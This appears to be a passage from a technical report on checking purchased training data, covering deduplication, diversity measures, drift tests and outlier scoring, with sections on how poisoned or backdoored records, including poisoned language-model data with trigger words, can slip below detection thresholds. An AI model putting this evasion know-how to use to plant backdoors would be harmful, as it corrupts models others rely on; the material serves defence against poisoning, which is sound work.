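Comparing every pair is too slow for large datasets, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. MinHash shortens the work. A hash function assigns a number to every sequence in a document, and the program keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature made of these numbers.

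The pipeline in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) computes 112 such numbers per document and splits them into 14 bands of eight. It compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For a pair with similarity *s*, the probability of that is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The probability that the pipeline compares a pair is 99.96% for a similarity of 0.9, 92% for 0.8 and 21% for 0.6. Its threshold is 0.8, so it never compares about 8% of the pairs with exactly that similarity. The Reflection Team calls its own version a "practical but imperfect control", partly for this reason and partly because the method does not assess meaning.

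The measured duplicate rate varies considerably with the detection method. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a rate of 5.81% for exact matching and 31.32% for MinHash on 13,197 prompts that real users typed into a chatbot.

Paraphrases share few character sequences, so MinHash misses them. The data pipeline in *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to verify factual claims, therefore makes a second pass with embeddings. It keeps the first claim in a group and drops later ones whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.70. This threshold is aggressive, and two claims about the same event could reach it even if they contradict each other. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a faster method for matching character sequences, describes the two approaches as complementary because they detect different kinds of duplicates.

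*CuratorKIT* (2026) offers all three methods (SHA-256, MinHash and embeddings) in one toolkit. It saves its embedding index to disk, so it can detect a sample in a new delivery that repeats one accepted months earlier.

Removing duplicates offers some protection against poisoning, because an attacker who submits the same document hundreds of times may end up with only one copy in the training set. It probably does little against the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, because the rest of the page differs around each copy.

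### The embedding decides what counts as different

Templated or machine-written text often repeats itself in ways that a duplicate detector misses. Su, Velayuthan and their team compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The Vendi scores were close when computed with embeddings of meaning, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models. With embeddings of writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57, and the mean pairwise distance was almost four times as large for people. A company that bought customer reviews and measured only how varied their meaning was might not notice that one model had written all of them. But a low style score doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, since a single human author or a strict house style could have the same effect.

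Embeddings can also reflect unintended properties, such as document length. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) selected web documents for a high embedding-based Vendi score, and the chosen documents averaged 827 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,230 in a random selection. Many embedding models also cut off long inputs at a fixed length. Text after the cut doesn't affect the score unless the engineer splits the document into chunks, as *emb-diversity* allows.

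Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on 450 datasets of 10,000 items each. Of these, 375 contained simulated embeddings and 75 contained sentences from Wikipedia. The datasets came in series of five that differed in only one respect:

- variety, with 10 to 50 topics;
- balance, from equal topics to a mix where one topic has half the items;
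- disparity, with 50 topics drawn from between 10 and 50 broader domains.

The test scored each measure on how well it ranked the five datasets, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect. On simulated data, six measures averaged at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between runs. No measure did this on real sentences, where Graph Entropy came first with an average of 0.88, followed by a clustering measure at 0.85, nearest-neighbour distance at 0.82 and the Vendi score at 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was roughly half its value on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

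Graph Entropy converts each item's distances to all the others into shares, computes the entropy of those shares, and adds up the results. It ranks datasets well, but its values are hard to interpret. For 1,000 items, the maximum is about 6,907. In the test on news, abstracts, GitHub and YouTube, it started at 6,898.4, fell to 6,897.5 when the second source was added, and ended at 6,902.2. The score also grows with the number of items, so an engineer can't use it to compare datasets of different sizes. The Vendi score is easier to interpret and took about 3% as long to compute as mean pairwise distance, which took around ten seconds for 10,000 items.

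The rankings changed with the embedding model, even among models meant to capture meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the team switched models. Engineers therefore need the embedding model's name and version to interpret or reproduce a diversity score. The benchmark also tests only the order of datasets, so it doesn't show whether a drop of, for example, 5% matters.

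### Do higher scores produce better models?

Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, tested this on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They selected many subsets, each a tenth of the collection, and trained the same small image classifier on each with the same amount of computing. For embeddings, they used gradients, which record how each photograph would change the model's last layer during training. Some subsets were random. For others, they pushed a score as high or as low as they could. A much faster algorithm for optimising the Vendi score made this possible.

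Across the subsets, the Vendi score was almost uncorrelated with test accuracy. Accuracy rose with the score up to a point and then fell sharply. When every subset had equal numbers from each class, the correlation was strongly negative.

Another score, facility location, did much better. It goes through every item in the full collection, finds the most similar item in the subset, and adds up those similarities:

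*F* = Σⱼ maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *j* runs over the whole collection and *i* over the subset. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.917, or 0.930 for the class-balanced subsets.

The earlier toy example shows why the two scores disagree. Suppose an engineer can keep only two items from the collection A, A, B, B, C, where C is nonsense. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} both have a Vendi score of 2. But {A, B} has a facility-location score of 4, because it represents four of the five items, while {A, C} scores 3, because C resembles nothing else and so adds only one point. In the ImageNet classes that the team displayed, subsets with low facility-location scores contained more mislabelled pictures and more pictures where the object was barely visible.

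The comparison somewhat favours facility location. Many of the subsets were chosen by maximising or minimising the facility location score, which gives them a wide range of scores and tends to raise the correlation. Facility location and the Vendi score also used different similarity functions. In a separate test, the task was to choose 356 photographs that covered as many of 356 Airbnb rooms as possible. Optimising facility location covered 317 rooms. Optimising the Vendi score covered 245, or 274 with a similarity function of the kind used for facility location, so the choice of function explains only part of the gap.

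Ba and colleagues also found a negative relationship between Vendi score and accuracy. They fine-tuned a language model on sets of 500 texts from five collections, choosing the texts either at random, from the centre of each collection, or from its edges. The edge sets had the highest average Vendi score (1.160) and the lowest accuracy (83.2%). This is weak evidence, since the random sets had the best accuracy (84.5%) with a Vendi score between those of the other two, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. A score near 1 for 500 different texts also suggests that the embedding made nearly all of them look alike.

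Other teams report that selecting for diversity helps. Lee and colleagues used a Vendi score based on gradients to select text from two web collections, DCLM and FineWeb, and trained language models with about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks:

| Selection method | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
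| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

The gains from diversity alone are small compared with the changes on individual benchmarks. On FineWeb, one benchmark fell by 6.6 points and another rose by 6.9. Adding diversity to a quality filter helped more, by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, selected web text for models of similar size. Compared with random selection, keeping the more varied half of the documents raised the Vendi score from 168 to 204 and average accuracy on seven language tasks from 47.66% to 48.17%. Keeping only 40% raised accuracy to 48.91%. A standard quality filter reached 50.21% on the same tasks, but the resulting model was worse at predicting code, apparently because the filter had discarded much of the code in the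 web text.

Two differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. Bilmes and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a positive trend because they tested only moderate Vendi scores, below the peak. The web text had also been filtered to remove much of the obvious rubbish, so an unusual document was more likely to be useful. But Lee and colleagues also raised their score very high, from 315 to about 804 on a sample of 500,000 documents, and still saw gains, so the peak for text, if there is one, may be at a different score than the peak for photographs.

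These researchers were choosing subsets of collections they already had, whereas a buyer has to evaluate a dataset they have just received. Facility location measures how well a subset represents a larger collection. It can't evaluate the buyer's dataset without such a collection, because any dataset represents itself perfectly and gets the maximum score. If the larger collection contains mostly the wrong kind of data, a high score only means that the subset resembles that collection.

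## Comparing a new batch with trusted data

An organisation that has bought data before can compare each new batch with a reference set of data it accepted earlier. Engineers usually start with fixed rules about what each field may contain, then test whether the values follow the same distribution as those in the reference set.

### Schema, range and missing-value rules

Suppose the hospital group now receives 10,000 lesion photographs a month, each with the patient's age, the hospital, the diagnosis and the lesion's diameter in millimetres. A schema lists the fields a record should have, the type of each field and the values it may take. For example, age must be a whole number from 0 to 110, the hospital must be A, B, C or D, and at most 2% of records may lack a diameter. Checking these rules takes little compute, and each alarm shows which field broke a rule.

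Google's TensorFlow Data Validation, an early open-source tool for this, can draft a schema automatically. According to O'Reilly's *Data Validation*, the program computes statistics for every field, such as its range, mean and share of missing values, and infers rules from them. It treats the first dataset as exactly representative of all later ones, so a field with no missing values in that dataset becomes required. Engineers then correct the draft by hand. By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the company's system to check several petabytes of data a day, according to *Data validation for machine learning* (2019). Amazon's Deequ also suggests rules based on a profile of the data and, according to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, can set thresholds from past quality figures.

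Wrong data can still satisfy the rules. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues describe in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* how engineers who need to keep a pipeline running declare fields as plain text, which accepts almost anything. Programs also fill gaps with valid values, so a missing age might become 0 and pass every check. Range rules can miss a change of units. If hospital B starts recording diameters in centimetres, a 6 mm mole becomes 0.6, which is still a possible diameter in millimetres. No single record breaks a rule, but a comparison with earlier batches would show that hospital B's recorded diameters had fallen to a tenth of their previous size.

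### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

For a field with categories, TensorFlow Data Validation can find the category whose share has changed most. In O'Reilly's example, the share of consumer complaints naming the company Experian differed by 1.7 percentage points between two datasets. The program raised an alarm because the difference exceeded the threshold of 1 point.

For numerical fields, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

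*D* = maxₓ |*F*new(*x*) − *F*ref(*x*)|

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of records with a value of *x* or less. If 40% of patients in the reference set are 50 or younger, but 46% in the new batch are, *D* is at least 0.06. Two random samples from the same population will also differ a little. With *n* records in one and *m* in the other, *D* exceeds the following threshold only about 5% of the time:

1.358 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*nm*))

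For 10,000 records on each side, the threshold is about 0.019.

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, works on bins. An engineer divides the values into *B* bins and compares each bin's share in the reference set, *p*ᵢ, with its share in the new batch, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Suppose ten bins each hold 10% of the reference set, and in the new batch 1% of all records have moved from one bin to another. The two bins now hold 9% and 11%:

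PSI = 0.01 × ln(1.1) − 0.01 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.002

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary rule that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. In this example, about 6.5% of all records, or nearly two-thirds of the first bin, would have to move for the PSI to reach even 0.1.

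The customary limits ignore the size of the batch. When nothing has changed, PSI behaves like (1/*n* + 1/*m*) times a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) explains. This gives the values that chance alone exceeds 5% of the time:

| Records on each side | KS statistic | PSI with ten bins |
|---|---|---|
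| 100 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000034 |

With 100 records on each side, PSI would exceed 0.1 about 83% of the time even if nothing had changed. With a million on each side, a limit of 0.1 is about 3,000 times what chance would explain, so the check could miss real changes. An engineer can avoid both problems by calculating the limit for each batch.

PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in the reference set but not in the new batch, so programs usually put a small number in empty bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can't exceed ln 2 but responds less to shifts.

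### How much poison can hide below the threshold

A small group of poisoned records can move these statistics only slightly. Suppose a share *e* of the new batch is poisoned, with distribution *G*, and the rest follows the reference distribution. Then:

*F*new = (1 − *e*)*F*ref + *eG*, so |*F*new − *F*ref| = *e*|*G* − *F*ref| ≤ *e*

If 1% of the hospital's 10,000 photographs are poisoned, they can shift the distribution of any field by at most 0.01, about half the KS threshold. A shift that large requires nearly all of them to have more extreme values than the sound records. Poisoned photographs with ordinary ages and diameters would cause almost no shift. PSI with its customary limit would also miss them. Even if they all fell into a bin that had held 0.01% of the reference set, the index would be about 0.046.

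Larger batches lower the KS threshold, but the new batch and the trusted data would each need about 590 billion records to bring it down to 0.00025%, the share of LAION-400M that Carlini and colleagues replaced.

### Comparing embeddings

Testing one field at a time can miss a change in how fields relate to each other. If the hospital field suddenly predicted the diagnosis, as in the earlier example of hospitals A and B, PSI would still be 0 for both fields as long as each kept its usual proportions. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) points out the same weakness in KS tests.

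Photographs and texts also have content that no field describes. Engineers can compare their embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = avg *k*(*x*, *x′*) + avg *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 avg *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x′* are embeddings from the reference set, *y* and *y′* are embeddings from the new batch, and *k* is a similarity that is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for very different ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, items from different sets are as similar on average as items from the same set, so the result is close to 0.

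To decide whether an MMD value is too large, a program pools the two sets, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD. Hinder and colleagues did this 2,500 times for each test. If the original value is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits, the program raises an alarm.

MMD² is even less sensitive than the KS statistic to a small poisoned share *e*, because it scales with the square of *e*. If 1% of a batch is poisoned, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of its value for a fully poisoned batch.

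Another test is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does no better than a coin toss on records it hasn't seen, the test has found no difference. When a share *e* of the new batch is poisoned, even a perfect classifier can reach an accuracy of only 50% + *e*/2, or 50.5% when *e* is 1%. Random guessing scores above 50.8% on 10,000 test records about 5% of the time, so the test can easily miss poisoning at that level. The classifier is more useful for explaining an alarm, since an engineer can look at the photographs it most confidently identifies as new and see what they have in common.

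### Too many alarms

Testing each of a dataset's 300 fields at the 5% significance level will produce about 15 false alarms on average when nothing has changed.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A field then triggers an alarm only if its *p*-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) is at most 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the batch at or below 5%. It also raises the KS threshold for 10,000 records from 0.019 to about 0.031, so a larger share of poison can go unnoticed.

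The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.05/300, and flags every field up to that rank. If the three smallest *p*-values are 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0004, and the others are all above 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three fields, whereas Bonferroni flags only the first. On average, at most 5% of the fields it flags are false alarms, if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

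Neither method helps with differences that are real but harmless. With a million records in each dataset, a KS test will detect a slight summer increase in visits to skin clinics. Biessmann and colleagues add that a field can change a great deal without affecting a model that doesn't rely on that field.

In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in two of a large technology company's recommendation systems, each with at least 20,000 fields. The company already had schema rules, but corrupted data still got through. Engineers had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to tune its thresholds by hand.

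Many false alarms came from comparing a day only with the day before or with all past data combined, which makes every Saturday look odd. The team's program, GATE, stores a summary of each day, made up of six statistics per field, including the mean and the share of missing values. It averages these statistics over groups of correlated fields so that one fault doesn't set off hundreds of alarms. It then measures how far today's summary is from those of the most similar earlier days, so a Saturday can match other Saturdays.

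Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's performance or the rate of user clicks worsened by a set amount. They set each method to catch 90% of the bad days, then measured what share of its alarms were correct. Their best method's share was 2.9 times that of an existing nearest-neighbour method on one system and 1.3 times on the other. But each test covered only about a month, and the first system had five to ten bad days, depending on the definition. The tests also provide little evidence about how well the methods detect backdoors, which seldom show up in ordinary performance figures.

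### Does gradual change mean drift?

Once a test has found a real change, someone has to work out the cause. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, gradual change is more likely to be data drift (a natural shift in the data over time), while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. They wrote this rule of thumb for monitoring models in use, so applying it to incoming batches extends it beyond its original purpose.

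Abrupt changes often have innocent causes. The same guidance lists a field switching from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change is sudden. Shankar and colleagues found that engineering bugs corrupt some fields almost all the time. An organisation that treated every sudden change as an attack would spend most of its time investigating software bugs.

The other half of the rule is more dangerous, because an attacker can move slowly. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on traffic from Abilene, an American research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which a week's traffic varied most. It treated these as normal and flagged traffic in the following week that departed from them. It missed 4% of simulated denial-of-service attacks,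 which flood a network with traffic.

An attacker who controlled one point in the network could add junk traffic before an attack, so that the detector learned to accept more variation there. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week raised the miss rate to 24%. With the "Boiling Frog" strategy, in which the attacker increased the volume by only 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection rose to 50%.

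The same thing can happen if the reference set is the previous month's photographs. Suppose the poisoned share of each batch rises by half a percentage point a month. From one month to the next, the distribution of any field moves by at most 0.005, far below the KS threshold of 0.019. After a year, 6% of the batch is poisoned. If the poison has unusual values in some field, a comparison with the original reference set could then show a shift of up to 0.06, about three times the threshold.

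It therefore helps to keep a fixed reference set alongside the recent one. Comparisons with the fixed set will also trigger alarms for genuine drift, which someone will have to explain. Hinder and colleagues showed that fixed, growing and sliding reference sets can each miss some patterns of change, and that a combination of detectors misses only the changes that every detector in it misses.

Comparing new data with a fixed baseline can still miss slow corruption. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and tested detectors that compared prediction errors with those from before the corruption began. The detectors almost always flagged corruption above a certain rate and almost never flagged it below that rate. On one robot, this threshold varied about tenfold with the detector's settings. The thresholds for sensor streams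 don't carry over to training datasets, but an organisation could look for its own by adding known corruption to a copy of an accepted batch.

Other defences limit the attacker's influence on the reference set. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues developed a detector based on a version of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme values. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that poisoning had little effect on it. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that measures distance from a regularly updated average. An attacker with full control of the incoming data could move the average, but suitable limits, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the data, could make this arbitrarily difficult. The hospital group could similarly cap any one supplier's share of the reference set.

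The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence of its cause. The provenance record is better evidence, since it may show that the change began when a clinic replaced its cameras, or that all the unusual photographs came from one new contractor.

### When the reference set is already poisoned

A reference set may contain poison from the start. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what this does to a test that ranks each new record's anomaly score, a number for how unusual the record is, against the scores of *n* reference records:

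*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (1 + *n*)

With 999 clean reference records and a limit of 1%, the test flags a new record if at most nine reference records score at least as high. If poisoned records always score higher than sound ones, the test catches all of them. But if 20 of the 999 reference records contain the same kind of poison, a new poisoned record must rank in the top ten of the 21 poisoned records to be flagged, so the detection rate falls to 10/21, or about 48%. With 50 poisoned reference records, it falls to about 20%. The test also stops flagging any sound records, so the organisation might think it is working unusually well.

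Bashari and colleagues found the same tendency towards fewer false alarms on nine datasets, often with more missed outliers. Deleting the most unusual reference records is a risky remedy because some of them are sound, and without them the test later flags too many sound records. The team instead had someone label a few of the highest-scoring records, for example 50, and removed only the confirmed outliers, which restored much of the lost detection. Their analysis assumes that outliers usually score high, but an attacker would try to keep malicious records from scoring high.

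The damage also depends on the detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal readings from a water-treatment testbed, then mixed in readings recorded during attacks. They measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct; a perfect detector scores 1. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data cut the F1 of a nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to about 0.335. A PCA detector started at 0.813 and lost at most 0.045, even at 10%.

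Nearest-neighbour methods are vulnerable because a single attack reading in the reference set gives similar attacks a close neighbour. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect because it split the readings at random, so an attack reading added to the training data could come from moments before or after one in the test set.

PCA performed well when Ozbek and colleagues added recorded attack readings that were not tailored to any detector. In the Abilene experiment, poisoning defeated a PCA detector, but Rubinstein's team had designed their junk traffic to mislead PCA. A detector that tolerates accidental contamination may therefore still fail against someone who knows how it works. Organisations should record which batches went into the reference set, whichever detector they use, so that engineers can rebuild the set without a supplier's data if that data turns out to be poisoned.

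## Scoring individual records as outliers

The results of comparing whole batches barely change when 1% of a batch is poisoned. An engineer can instead give each record an anomaly score and inspect the highest-scoring records first. The methods below need no known examples of poisoned records and don't use the model that the organisation plans to train.

### Distance from the centre

The simplest score for a single field is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean. DataEval's *Data Integrity* describes how the toolkit applies it to 14 properties of each image, including brightness, sharpness and width. By default, the toolkit flags an image if any one property is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The test requires little computation and finds black frames, overexposed pictures and wrongly resized files. However, it would flag about 3.7%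 of valid images by chance even if the properties were independent and normally distributed.

Testing one property at a time also misses odd combinations. Suppose a program measures the width of each skin lesion in pixels, and this width has a correlation of 0.9 with the diameter that the hospital recorded. The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account:

*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

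Here *x* is the record's list of numbers, *μ* is the list of means, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each field and how much each pair of fields varies together. A lesion two standard deviations above the mean on both measurements has a distance of 2.1. A lesion two above in pixels but two below in recorded diameter has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone. The usual cutoff for two fields is 2.7, so only the second record gets a flag. This mismatch could appear if a hospital started recording diameters in centimetres instead of millimetres.

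The same formula works on embeddings. The program reads the data once to estimate *μ* and *Σ* and again to score it, and the work grows with the number of records times the square of the number of fields. A million embeddings of 768 numbers need about 600 billion multiplications per pass, which take a modern server minutes at most. The formula's main weakness is that it uses a single centre. If a dataset has two separate groups of photographs, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and a corrupted record there gets a low score.

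### Distance from the neighbours

Nearest-neighbour scoring measures how far each embedding is from its *k*-th closest neighbour, so it works however many groups the dataset contains. It can find a picture of a dog among images of lesions even if the picture's brightness and size are ordinary.

Outlier scoring based on a record's *k* nearest neighbours fails when the bad records resemble one another. If an attacker plants 250 similar records and *k* is 10, each has more than enough close neighbours to look normal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, found this pattern in poisoned data for translation and question answering. The poisoned responses lay closer together than the clean ones because they shared the same malicious wording.

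Chen and colleagues therefore built a detector that looks for tight groups. It sets aside responses that disagree with the output of a small reference model, clusters them, and treats every cluster except the loosest as poison. In the main tests, it caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned records with almost no false alarms. But it also rejected up to 9.4% of the records in unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, probably because the method assumes that some records are poisoned.

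Exact neighbour search is slow for large datasets because it compares every pair of records. Approximate search is much faster but may miss some neighbours.

### Isolation forests

*Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, by Liu, Ting and Zhou, describes a method that finds outliers without computing distances. The program takes a small random sample of records, picks a field at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that field. It keeps cutting until every record is alone. Unusual records tend to need fewer cuts. If 255 lesions measure between 2 and 12 mm and a faulty entry reads 100 mm, the first cut on diameter isolates the faulty entry 90% of the time.

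The program repeats this with many samples, each of which produces a "tree" of cuts, and turns the average number of cuts, *h*, into a score:

*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

Here *c* is the expected number of cuts for a typical record, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. A typical record scores 0.5, and one that needs only four cuts scores 0.76.

Isolation forest needs less computation than most methods for large tables. By default, Weka's *IsolationForest* builds 100 trees from 256 records each, so building the forest needs at most 25,600 records, however large the dataset is. Every record then passes through 100 short trees. Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. That proof doesn't cover a poisoned record with ordinary values in every field. The method can also miss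 the mismatch between diameter and pixel width, because each cut uses only one field.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a short code and then tries to rebuild the original. Engineers train it on data they believe is sound. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The network should rebuild records less accurately when they contain patterns unlike those in its training data, so a high error can reveal a pasted-in patch or a strange sensor reading.

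Training takes most of the computation. Scoring takes one pass through the network per record and doesn't require keeping the training data in memory. But averaging the error over an image can hide a small fault. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers 0.6% of a 320 by 320 image, so even if its error is ten times the usual level, the image's average rises by only 5.5%.

### Perplexity

For text, engineers can use a language model that someone else has already trained. The model assigns a probability *p*ᵢ to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how unexpected the whole text is:

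PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. High values can indicate garbled text, the wrong language or a nonsense word that an attacker inserted as a trigger.

A single strange word has little effect on the perplexity of a long text. Adding a token with a probability of one in a million to 100 ordinary tokens raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 22. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a variant that scores short windows of text separately. In a ten-token window, the same token would raise the perplexity to about 59.

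Another approach, ONION, deletes one word at a time and checks whether the perplexity falls. Chen and colleagues found that it caught all the poisoned records with rare-word triggers, but also flagged between 59% and 85% of the clean records. On the translation data, it needed about 1.1 trillion arithmetic operations per record, over five times as many as their own method. Perplexity also doesn't help detect poison written in fluent prose. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless ones.

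### Masking and swamping

All these scores depend on an estimate of what is normal, and bad records can distort that estimate. In masking, the distortion makes the bad records look normal. In swamping, it makes good records look abnormal.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates masking with five measurements of the same length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 63.1 and 6.28. The fourth has a misplaced decimal point, which raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so its z-score is only 1.79. With five values, no z-score can exceed 1.79, however large the error.

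Masking can happen in large datasets too, if enough records share a fault. When a share *e* of the records has the same wrong value, their z-score can't exceed √((1 − *e*)/*e*), however extreme the value is. At 10% the maximum is 3, so DataEval's z-score test would flag none of them. By contrast, 250 bad records in a million could score as high as 63. But if those 250 all belonged to a class of 2,000 photographs and the engineer scored each class separately, the maximum would be 2.6.

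In a simulation of 200 cases in *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), 20 outliers pulled an ordinary regression towards themselves. As a result, the regression missed outliers (masking) and flagged many clean cases (swamping). A robust regression, designed to follow the majority of the data, identified all 20 outliers and flagged almost no clean cases.

Robust estimates of centre and spread work the same way. For a single field, the engineer replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a scaled median of the distances from that median. In the example of the five lengths, the faulty value then scores 1,277.5 instead of 1.79. DataEval offers a similar test with a default limit of 3.5.

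The minimum covariance determinant is a standard choice for scoring records on several fields at once. It finds the most tightly packed subset of a chosen size, such as three-quarters of the records, and estimates the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* from that subset alone. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) applies the method to 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged no wines, while the robust version, which uses the subset's estimates, clearly separated seven from the rest.

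Checking every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts from many small random subsets. It estimates the centre and spread from each, keeps the records closest to that centre, and repeats until the subset stops changing. Estimates based on about half the records can withstand contamination of almost 50%, but they are less precise than estimates from a larger subset. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend having at least five records per dimension and using other methods above about 20 dimensions, so an engineer would normally have to reduce the dimensions of embeddings first.

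Isolation forests use small samples to reduce masking, where anomalies make one another harder to detect. If 250 records in a million are poisoned, about 94% of samples of 256 records contain none of them, so poisoned records seldom appear together in a sample.

### Why most alarms are false

When few records are poisoned, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 records in a dataset of 1,000,000 are poisoned. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 225 of them, along with about 9,998 of the 999,750 clean records. About 2% of the roughly 10,200 flagged records are poisoned.

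In general, if a share *e* of the records is poisoned, the detection rate is *T* and the false-positive rate is *F*, the poisoned share of the flagged records is:

*eT* / (*eT* + (1 − *e*)*F*)

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Records flagged | Share of flagged records that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 10,223 | 2.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,248 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,225 | 18% |
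| 90% | 0.01% | 325 | 69% |

When poisoned records are rare, the share of flagged records that are actually poisoned depends much more on reducing false positives than on catching every poisoned record. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about network intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false alarm rate limits such systems.

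A detector like this can still save a lot of work. A reviewer would find one poisoned record in every 45 flagged records, compared with one in every 4,000 records picked at random. But at a minute each, checking all the flagged records would take about 170 hours, and the reviewer might not recognise a poisoned record on sight.

Deleting all the flagged records without review would remove only 1% of the sound data, but that 1% wouldn't be a random sample. OWASP warns that false positives can cause rare but valid records to be removed. In the lesion photographs, these might include the few melanomas in young patients, which the model most needs to learn from.

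### AutoDetect

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested outlier scoring on images for object detection, where a model must locate objects as well as name them (*AutoDetect*, 2025). They used two public collections of everyday scenes, MS COCO and VOC2007, and built a third dataset, MilCivVeh, from 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

The poisoning method comes from an attack called BadDet, which adds a small patch to some training images and changes the object labels to a class the attacker chooses. The attack aims to make the model mistake objects for that class whenever the patch is in view. The main detection test used a colourful 25 by 25 pixel square, blended into a random place in each 320 by 320 pixel image.

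AutoDetect uses an autoencoder trained on MS COCO. It slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the image, averages the reconstruction error inside the window at each position, and uses the highest average as the image's score, so that a small patch isn't lost in an average over the whole image. It then compares this score with the window errors from a small set of clean images, of which 99 were enough for MilCivVeh.

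Liezenga and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | MS COCO | VOC2007 | MilCivVeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | – |
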